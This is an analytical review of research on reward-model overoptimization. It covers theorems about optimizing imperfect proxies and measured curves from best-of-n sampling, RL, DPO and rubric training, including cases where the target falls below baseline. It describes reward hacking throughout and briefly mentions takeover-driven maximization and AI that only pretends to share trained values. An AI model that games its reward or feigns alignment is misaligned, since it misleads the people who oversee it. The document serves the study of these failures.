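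The terabytes are probably an overestimate. They measure a full description of one history, whereas the first factor in the theorem is only the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe, that takes about 20 bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were as rare as meaningful text among random strings of characters. They may well be that rare among all conceivable logs, but most of those logs are noise that no policy could produce. The relevant proportion is the one among outcomes the agent can attain, which the theorem assumes is the same.

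### Gains from limited capability

The same paper proves that a poor proxy can still be useful to a weaker optimizer. The agent now starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximizes the proxy with a KL penalty for moving away from that mixture. Marklund and colleagues show in Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that any budget of bits, however small, allows a proxy that raises the expected target above c at some level of optimization pressure. The theorem requires only some chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

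The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of V plus a lot of independent noise. The noise weakens the relation between proxy and target but doesn't reverse it, so their covariance among the starting policies is positive. By the covariance criterion, a small amount of optimization then raises the expected target.

The theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. A given proxy may not be suitable, and one whose errors favour bad outcomes could do harm from the first step. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gain or the point at which to stop. If a proxy is almost all noise, the gain from a small step would be tiny.

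### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that learning that one outcome is disastrous gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single log entry. Real reward models generalize between similar cases, so Marklund and colleagues add a second theorem that groups outcomes into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same target value, and values are independent across clusters. The bound keeps its form, but a becomes the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

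They argue that clustering may not help. If similar outcomes are all attainable in the same environments, a cluster is no easier to attain than any one of its members. But clustering helps a lot if similar outcomes are attainable in different environments. Suppose each cluster in the toy case has 1,000 outcomes, each attainable independently with probability 1/1,000. At least one outcome in a given cluster is then attainable 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 5,500 bits to about 9. A power company, for example, will accept countless detailed histories in which the lights stay on, and some of them are probably attainable in almost any weather. The number of bits therefore depends on how broadly a proxy's information generalizes, which the theorem takes as given.

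The theorem also assumes that the proxy is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues propose relaxing this assumption. A designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want from the environment itself. The designer would no longer need to evaluate 1,000 groups of outcomes in advance, because it would become clear which group was attainable.

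In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a simpler version of this remedy, which is to stop whenever things get worse and then look for a better proxy. Someone must notice whether the target is rising or falling, but people often use proxies because they can't measure the target. Harm may also appear late or have other causes. The agent must also let people switch it off, although Neth considers this an easier problem than writing a perfect proxy for every situation.

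The proof depends on full maximization and on how the agent breaks ties. If the proxy gives every outcome the same score, the agent in the model goes down a fixed list of outcome distributions and brings about the first one it can, however strange. If it fell back on a harmless default policy instead, this proxy would carry zero bits and still achieve the contemporary value, which would contradict Theorem 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that does something ordinary unless its objective gives it a reason not to. It also doesn't cover objectives that score actions instead of outcomes, such as imitating what people do.

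Today's systems fit the assumption poorly, because developers commonly stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, which doesn't explicitly maximize anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this. They leave open when such models are safe, since some researchers worry that the models may behave as if they were pursuing an objective.

### The average worth of unvetted options

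Even if all these assumptions hold, a lack of information does harm only if p is below c. In best-of-n sampling, selecting with a useless proxy amounts to picking at random from the reference policy's responses, so the expected target value stays at the baseline. The agent in Theorem 1 instead selects from all the outcomes it could bring about, and the average of that pool can be much lower.

Take an agent that can choose between 1,000 familiar plans, 95% of which are safe, and 999,000 exotic ones, 1% of which are safe. Safe plans are worth 1 and unsafe ones 0. The agent picks the plan with the highest proxy score, and the chance that this plan is safe depends on both the proxy and the pool:

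| Proxy | Searching only familiar plans | Searching all one million plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the target | 95% | 1% |
| Target plus normal noise, standard deviation 1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Target plus normal noise, standard deviation 0.5 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The noise is independent of the target in every row. If the agent searches only the familiar plans, a bad proxy makes it miss some potential gains but never leaves it below 95%. If it searches all one million plans, it can lose nearly everything with the same proxy. The last row shows that an imperfect proxy can make even the wide search safe if it gives some information about every plan, including the exotic ones.

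Marklund and colleagues support the claim that unvetted outcomes are bad with examples such as the robot, but they do not prove it. The claim is somewhat plausible, because people need breathable air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an arbitrary rearrangement of matter would probably provide none of these. But an arbitrary goal may not require rearranging much. A robot whose goal is for its camera to record a certain image could display that image on a screen and leave everything else alone. The outcome is disastrous only if the robot can raise its score further by taking over more of the world, for instance to make sure nobody ever turns off the screen.

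Neth proposes a condition, called Actual Balance, under which completely optimizing a proxy that omits a good leaves the world worse off than it is now, rather than just missing possible gains. It requires that some omitted good is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the status quo. Unlike the compactness condition of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Actual Balance allows for a limit to how bad things can get. But it comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it states that no amount of the measured goods can make up for losing the unmeasured one. This is less plausible for many other things that proxies leave out than it is for breathable air.

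### Whether human value is fragile

Long before these theorems, people informally debated how good the results of optimizing a slightly wrong objective would be. In 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that losing one of its many components can make the future worthless. An optimizer that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. One that gives no weight to conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. In its best form, the argument requires only that some errors, not necessarily most, are fatal and that a powerful optimizer will fully exploit whatever its objective gets wrong.

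Grace (2022) replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that setting a component of value to zero is an odd test of fragility. Human faces would be fragile by the same test, because a face without a nose looks wrong. Someone drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as someone writing down human values might forget boredom. But systems that learn from many examples make different mistakes. Image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, and Grace suggests that an AI that learned her values as well as existing systems have learned faces might carry them out better than she does.

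Grace also questions how close an AI's values need to be to human values. People's values differ, and probably would even after long reflection, so human values occupy a region instead of a single point. A future shaped by an AI whose values fell within that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by some other person. Showing that nobody can align an AI perfectly is therefore not enough to predict disaster. She allows that training might produce a system that only pretends to share the values it was trained on, and whose real values could be arbitrarily far from human ones.

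Critics of the analogy answer that sampling a face differs from maximizing a face score. An image generator samples from a learned distribution of realistic pictures. An agent that looks for the best possible future is more like a program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest, and that search can end in a pattern nobody would recognize as a face. People are also excellent judges of faces but poor judges of unfamiliar futures, so the examples an AI learns values from may contain mistakes that photographs of faces don't.

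Defenders of the analogy reply that an agent doesn't have to search for whatever most strongly activates its own evaluator. People who want friends don't usually look for the being that would most strongly activate their sense of friendliness. Grace adds an economic reason to expect AI systems to stop short of full maximization. If maximizing a slightly wrong goal tends to produce bad results, customers will prefer systems that pursue goals less relentlessly. She still expects the market to allow more maximization than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the customers.

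The two sides measure the size of an error differently. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of an objective is essentially a one-bit change but leads to the worst possible outcome. It adds that small changes usually have small effects. Suppose the target is −(x − 5)² and a learned proxy peaks at 5.1 instead of 5. Choosing the proxy's peak loses 0.01 of target value, however powerful the optimizer is. The minus sign is a tiny change to the formula, but it changes the value of each outcome by twice the size of the target value.

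The largest error among the outcomes the optimizer can reach limits the loss under full maximization. Yudkowsky's examples have a short description but a very large error somewhere. The face images that Grace cites show that errors are small on typical outputs. This is good evidence about a system that samples from what it has learned, but weak evidence about one that searches for extremes, because the faces it would find are not typical.

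### When maximizing the proxy is still the best choice

Knowing that a proxy is imperfect doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to optimize it less. *All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) considers an agent that knows its proxy but not the proxy's error. If the agent thinks every possible error is as likely as its negative, overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the expected target value of every policy equals its proxy score. Maximizing the proxy then maximizes the expected target value, even if the error could be huge.

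Armstrong uses the example of a nail factory to show that people rarely believe in such symmetry. The target is the number of real nails, and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent might turn all the metal it can find into straight pieces that aren't nails. If the error were reversed, the target would be twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of nails. Maximizing the proxy would serve that target very well, but nobody would want to pursue that target.

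If an agent knows that maximizing the proxy yields less of the target than some default policy does, then the error (the proxy score minus the target value) must grow by more than the proxy score between the default and the maximum. The more proxy score the agent could gain, the larger the error this implies. Suppose the default policy has a proxy score and a target value of 0, a moderate plan scores 5 on the proxy, and the top plan scores 10. The moderate plan's error averages zero, and the top plan's error is equally likely to be +20 or −20. Without more information, the top plan is the best choice because it is worth 10 on average. If the agent learns that maximizing does harm, the top plan's error must be +20, so that plan is worth −10 and the moderate plan, worth 5 on average, becomes the best choice.

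A comment on the post points out that the agent could respond by choosing a quite different plan with a proxy score of 9.9. Knowing that one plan is harmful rules out others only if the agent also knows something about how their errors are related. Another reader asks where an agent that knows only the proxy would get a probability distribution over errors.

Armstrong's argument also applies to Marklund and colleagues' toy case. Maximizing the proxy is a mistake there because 95% of uninformed policies lead to safe outcomes, while only 1% of attainable outcomes are safe. An agent that knew both figures and cared about the target would stay with an uninformed policy unless, given the proxy, some other outcome was more than 95% likely to be safe.

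## What the measured overoptimization curves show

Nobody has built the perfect maximizer in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, but researchers can optimize a learned reward model in small steps and measure the target along the way. Gao and colleagues were the first to do this systematically, using their 6-billion-parameter gold model as the target V.

They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and held out 10% of the pairs for validation. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 0.5 in V is half a standard deviation.

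The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The change in the expected target then follows

ΔV = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

ΔV = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β separately for each method and proxy. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

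### From the peak back to the baseline

The best-of-n formula is a parabola in d. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to the baseline at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β · exp(α/β − 1). The curve returns to the baseline at d = exp(α/β), where d is e times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there.

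The share of the peak gain that survives further optimization doesn't depend on α or β:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 3 | 46% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Overshooting the peak slightly therefore does little harm. With best-of-n sampling, overshooting by a lot also takes many more draws, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak comes at 100 draws, the target returns to the baseline at about 5 million. In an experiment with 60,000 draws, the target returns to the baseline only if it peaked at 32 draws or earlier. Reinforcement learning increases d faster. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows in proportion to the steps. By the formula, a run that peaks after 1,000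 steps returns to the baseline after about 2,700.

Gao and colleagues graph the fall in gold scores but don't quantify it. They write that the β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization. That limit lies far outside their data, and the formulas can't hold there if gold scores under the reference policy are roughly normal. By the KL bound for normal distributions, a policy at distance d then has an average gold score of at least −√2 · d, while the best-of-n formula falls like −βd². That formula must therefore fail by the time d exceeds (α + √2)/β, and the reinforcement learning formula must fail by the time log d exceeds the same number. The true loss is finite in any case, because responses have a maximum length. There are therefore finitely many of them, and a policy's average gold score can't be lower than that of the worst response.

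The gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgment, and a sample printed in the paper shows how the two can differ. When the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers and a sentence about potholes highest out of 30,000. The gold model gave "A sponge" 0.48 and the pothole sentence 0.55, but a person would have thought "A sponge" was the better answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second mismatch, between the labels and what people really want, so the curves may understate the loss in real use.

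### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β shrank as the proxy grew. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest change in β can move it a long way. If β falls from α/3 to α/4, the peak gain doubles and occurs at 7.4 times the KL divergence.

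More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons hardly helped, while training once on 8,000 helped a good deal. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

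The size of the optimized model had little effect on overoptimization, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

A KL penalty did not help either, because it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty made the policy stop changing sooner, which developers could also achieve by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

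Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but then reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n sampling.

Collecting new preferences during training should help, since a new proxy can learn from the responses that fooled the old one. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting the distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new proxy and the same constants. The total gain is then

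ΔV = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the peak gain is k times as large as with a single round, so two rounds would double it. The gain can't keep growing this way for many rounds. The formula gives unlimited gains as k grows only because its slope is infinite at zero, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to stop holding below some minimum distance per round.

Another early remedy was to score each response with several separately trained reward models and combine the scores. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles help against overoptimization. Later that year, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Combining scores can't remove an error that all the models share, and training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

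### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β). Solving for the proxy gives

U(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant,

where the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. Every policy therefore has an implicit proxy, and developers can adjust the policy directly until this implicit proxy predicts people's choices. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO).

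Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons, and tested seven strengths of the penalty. They tried DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. The target was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

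For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d, which is the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these results don't favour either formula.

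The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. In DPO the same network serves as policy and implicit proxy, so a larger model also means a larger proxy, and Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies help. The effect of model size here is therefore compatible with the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that were never compared. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy favours none of them, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that gives A and B 1% each and the unrated C 98% fits the data as well as one that gives each response a third. In a small simulated environment, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences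 absent from the data. For the same reason, fitting the preferences well does not guarantee good behaviour. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit proxy had no visible relation to the win rate.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has a target value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The developer sees M comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the values or the prompt, and may then move the policy at most K nats from a reference policy that ignores value. Whatever method the developer uses, the gain obeys

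ΔV ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two short parts, one for each term in the minimum. The limit from K is the same KL bound for normal distributions as before. To prove it, take any t > 0. A general inequality for KL divergence gives

t · ΔV ≤ K + log E₀[exp(t(V − μ))],

where E₀ is the average under the reference policy. For a normal V, the last term is t²σ²/2, so ΔV ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

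M limits the gain because the labels carry information only about the responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. Choosing a response that was not compared gains nothing on average, so the developer can do no better than to choose the best suitable response among those compared. The largest of m independent normal values averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

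A developer can come close to this limit by using all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete ranking. The gain is then at least about 1/√2 of the limit when M and K are large, since log √M is half of log M. Noisy labels don't change this in the long run, because the share of comparisons each response wins still identifies the best responses.

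The limit therefore rises very slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times the data. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM). The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is about log n − 1, so under this budget the number of draws should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The paper presents a larger budget as a risk of overoptimization, but its theorem doesn't imply that risk. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected value given the labels. The expected target under any policy then equals the expected proxy score, so as the budget grows, the target levels off and doesn't fall. Applying the same proof to −V shows that even the worst proxy can't push the target further below the baseline than the formula allows it to rise above it. If the target falls after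 a peak, the proxy's scores must differ from the expected values given the labels, and training a network doesn't guarantee that they will match.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues at a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the target, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n sampling with many values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score.

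With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score. A line in √M explained 80%, and a line in M explained 57%. Reweighting the responses exponentially instead of taking the best of n gave similar results. With realistic label noise, which reversed about a third of the comparisons, the fit dropped to around 95%.

The data clearly rule out fast growth, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. With the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. If the two curves agree at both ends of this range of M, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The statistical tests favoured √(log M) only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The fits also use only the peak of each curve, so they don't measure how far the gold score falls when n goes beyond the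 peak.

### Best-of-n on questions with known answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can measure the target directly, without a gold model. Yu and colleagues used a language model with 3 billion parameters and the OASST reward model. They tested up to 512 draws on GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks).

They also tried a remedy. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. The table gives accuracy in percent:

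| Benchmark | Peak, reward model alone | 512 draws, reward model alone | 512 draws, reward minus error | 512 draws, lowest error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The drop from peak accuracy ranges from a tenth of the peak on GSM8K to nine tenths on BIG-Bench Hard. On the two harder benchmarks, picking the most typical response worked better than using the reward model. The reward model often favoured long, detailed answers that ignored the required format, so some of these losses may reflect formatting as well as reasoning. Yu and colleagues chose OASST partly because it was a strong baseline for demonstrating reward hacking, so these results don't show how common such losses are.

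In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found no such decline on GSM8K. They generated 256 answers per problem with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with four other reward models, and counted a decline only if a 95% confidence interval excluded zero. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, no curve declined on either GSM8K or MATH-500. One reward model's curve on MATH-500 was still improving at 256 answers.

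Changing a reward model's input could make accuracy decline with more draws. When one reward model was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and was 6 points lower at 256. Accuracy didn't clearly decline when the question was masked but the usual chat format was kept, so the missing question doesn't fully explain the drop. A reward model's highest scores can apparently become unreliable just because the input looks different from its training data.

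For a broader view, Gui and colleagues turned to public data covering 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 draws. Clear declines occurred in four of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs:

| Reward model | Best number of draws | Accuracy lost by 32 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
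| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last three, any amount of selection was worse than taking a random program. One of these reward models has 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent this. The damage was easy to prevent where correct answers were available for checking. Gui and colleagues used half of the problems to choose a maximum number of draws and the other half to test it. For the six combinations whose top-scoring programs looked worse than average, this cap raised accuracy by 9 points over always using 32 draws. The other combinations showed no decline, but they were tested only up to 32 draws, and the proxy could still fail with more.

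In other recent work, some curves decline as the number of draws grows and others do not. In *RoBoN* (2025), ordinary best-of-n sampling lost accuracy on MATH-500 and another mathematics benchmark at the larger numbers of draws, which went up to 256. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports a mostly flat or rising curve for image generation, where a vision-language model picks the best image. Over all 398 prompts, accuracy was still rising at 32 draws. On the hard prompts, it rose until about 120 draws and then stayed level. The exception was a group of prompts about new objects, where accuracy peaked at 20 draws and was 0.6 points lower at 32.

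A nearly useless proxy doesn't have to do harm. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) covers 15 combinations of task and reward model with up to 30 draws. In the two cases where the proxy had almost no correlation with the target, the curves were nearly flat, as expected when selection is close to random. The losses on MBPP+ required reward models that, at the top of their range, scored wrong programs above correct ones.

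### Reinforcement learning on newer proxies

Many recent reinforcement learning runs replace the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks such runs, using the rubric score as the proxy and separate benchmarks as the target. In a medical run, both scores rose until about step 240, when the target peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy had reached 72% and the gap between the two had grown from 29 to 44 points, which puts the target at about 28%, only some 3 points below its peak. In a science run, the target fell 22 points from its peak over the same number of steps. The losses differed by a factor of about seven, even though the training and the kind of proxy were similar.

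The worst of these results is in *Better Call Reward* (2026), where a model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 points after training on legal questions. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

The decline began early, with accuracy on a smaller test set falling from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. If that figure referred to whole responses, it would be too small to change the probability of any event by much, and could account for at most about 8 of the 17 points. Chance variation among the 84 questions may explain part of the rest, but the logged figure is more likely an average per token. Comparing peaks across papers by KL divergence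 therefore requires knowing whether each paper reports it per token or per response.

*MEND* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it trains the same image generator with the same method on different proxies. The first proxy was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. After 200 updates, the images' average rating from HPSv3, a separate preference model, had risen from −6.6 to 3.3. About 96% of that gain came in the first 50 updates, and the rating then levelled off without falling, although the images became less varied. When the proxy was a model that predicts how beautiful an image looks, its score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 over 200 updates, while the ratings from every other evaluator collapsed. With a third proxy, HPSv2.1, the HPSv3 rating fell between updates 100 and 200. The difference between a plateau and a collapse therefore came from the proxy.

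## Which regime learned reward models occupy

The tail of a reward model's scores is the easiest to check of the conditions set out so far, because checking it requires only the reward model and a large supply of text, without any measurement of the target.

### Measuring the tail

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models give the higher score to the better of two responses. One was a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model.

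They looked for heavy tails in two ways. The first was a Q-Q plot, which sorts the scores and plots each one against the value a reference distribution predicts for its rank. The points form a straight line if the scores follow the reference distribution. When the reference is exponential, a curve that bends upwards at the top indicates a heavier tail than exponential, and one that bends downwards indicates a lighter tail.

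The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores u₁, …, uₖ and compares them with the next highest:

H = (1/k) · [log(u₁/uₖ₊₁) + … + log(uₖ/uₖ₊₁)].

If P(U > t) falls like 1/tᵃ, H is about 1/a for any small enough k, so a graph of H against k levels off. With a light tail, H keeps shrinking as k gets smaller, because the highest scores exceed the cut-off by smaller and smaller percentages.

Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked roughly normal. For Llama's text, the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimates never stabilized. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal one, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 for part of the range, which would correspond to a tail of 1/t⁵. But the top 550 of 30,000 values from an exponential distribution, which has a light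 tail, also give an estimate of about 0.21. Adding a constant to every score changes the estimate too, and that constant is arbitrary because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for optimization than random tokens.

Sampling can't reach the far end of the tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly, repeatedly swapping tokens and using the reward model's gradients to choose promising replacements. After 1,000 rounds, the best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. (The paper prints the average without its minus sign, but the result requires it.) Llama would write that text with a probability of about exp(−1340). A policy that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has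 a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gains only 0.026 points of reward. With the same KL divergence, keeping only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's texts would raise a normally distributed score by almost five standard deviations. For the 1% policy to gain even one point per nat, the text it adds would have to score more than 1,300.

This is good evidence against one exploit that requires little KL divergence, but it doesn't rule out others. The search maximized the score without regard to probability and ended with text about as unlikely as random tokens. A search that also favoured plausible text might find a less extreme score at a far lower KL divergence. The 16,000 sampled texts show what best-of-n sampling would encounter with up to about 16,000 draws. Best-of-n can make any response at most n times as likely, so a flaw found in one response per million would appear in at most one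 in a thousand selected responses when n is 1,000. A rising curve therefore doesn't show what would happen with more draws, as Gui and colleagues warn.

Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores for text from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to change the tail index, a measure of how heavy the tail is, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 also looked heavy-tailed, but their tails were light once Zhou converted them to log-odds. At a more extreme cut-off, one model's tail looked falsely light because many of its scores were close to the upper limit. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable. The scores they measured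 aren't bounded, so they avoid the distortions of a bounded scale, but estimates from small samples can still be wrong in either direction, which makes their main finding less certain.

In later work, Zhang and colleagues also remark that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to add heavy tails artificially for their experiments. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to each prompt separately, but its scores lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator measures how they cluster near the maximum. Those estimates don't show whether an unbounded score has a heavy tail.

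The light tails matter most for training with a KL penalty, which uses the raw scores, whereas best-of-n uses only their order. Replacing every score s with exp(s) turns normal scores into heavy-tailed lognormal ones, but best-of-n still picks the same response. In the public data that Gui and colleagues analysed, the spread of a reward model's top scores predicted where limiting the number of draws would help no better than guessing. The share of response pairs that the reward model ranked correctly was a much better predictor. Given one case where the limit helped and one where it didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the first 97% of the time.

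### Why the curves turn down anyway

Light-tailed independent error can't explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. As already mentioned, the error may have depended on the target, or their reward models may have had heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models. Light-tailed scores also don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, because a heavy-tailed target and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Reward models may also fail on responses unlike those they were trained on.

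Heavy tails alone can't explain the worst results, because independent error, however heavy its tail, can at worst lower the expected target to the baseline. On the short programs described earlier, choosing the best of 32 by Starling-7B's score was much less accurate than choosing at random. Starling-7B appears to be the same reward model whose scores for chat text looked light-tailed. Best of 32 uses only 2.5 nats, and every program was an ordinary sample from the original model. The errors must therefore have tended to raise the scores of wrong programs relative to correct ones. The same need not be true of chat responses, but the chatbot that Laidlaw and colleagues trained without a penalty also fell below its baseline.

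Even light-tailed error can do this if its spread depends on the target, as the earlier examples of unbiased evaluators showed. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal error, the expected target approaches the value at which the spread is largest, so a proxy that is noisiest on the worst responses ends up selecting them. In simulations with this pattern, the target clearly declined within 512 draws in four of six settings, and in one it ended below random selection. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Reward models could plausibly have such errors, because answers can be bad in more ways than they can be good, and some kinds of bad answer will be rare in the training data.

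That last possibility overlaps with failure outside the training data, but the remedy differs. If a reward model overrates strange responses because its training data contained none, people can label some and retrain it. More labels of the same kind will preserve the error, though, when the model overrates flattering responses because the people who labelled its data liked them.

| Explanation | Average target among top scorers | Effect of labelling optimized responses and retraining |
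|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed independent error | Returns towards the baseline but not below it | Small, unless the tail becomes lighter |
| Error that depends on the target | Can fall below the baseline, even for familiar responses | Depends on whether the labels share the error |
| Failure outside the training data | Falls where responses become unfamiliar | Large |

Researchers could fill in the middle column by drawing thousands of responses per prompt from the reference policy and having people rate both the responses the proxy scores highest and a random sample. Comparing the proxy's errors on good and bad responses would show whether error and target are independent. Curves of the average gold score can't show this, because different kinds of error can produce the same average.

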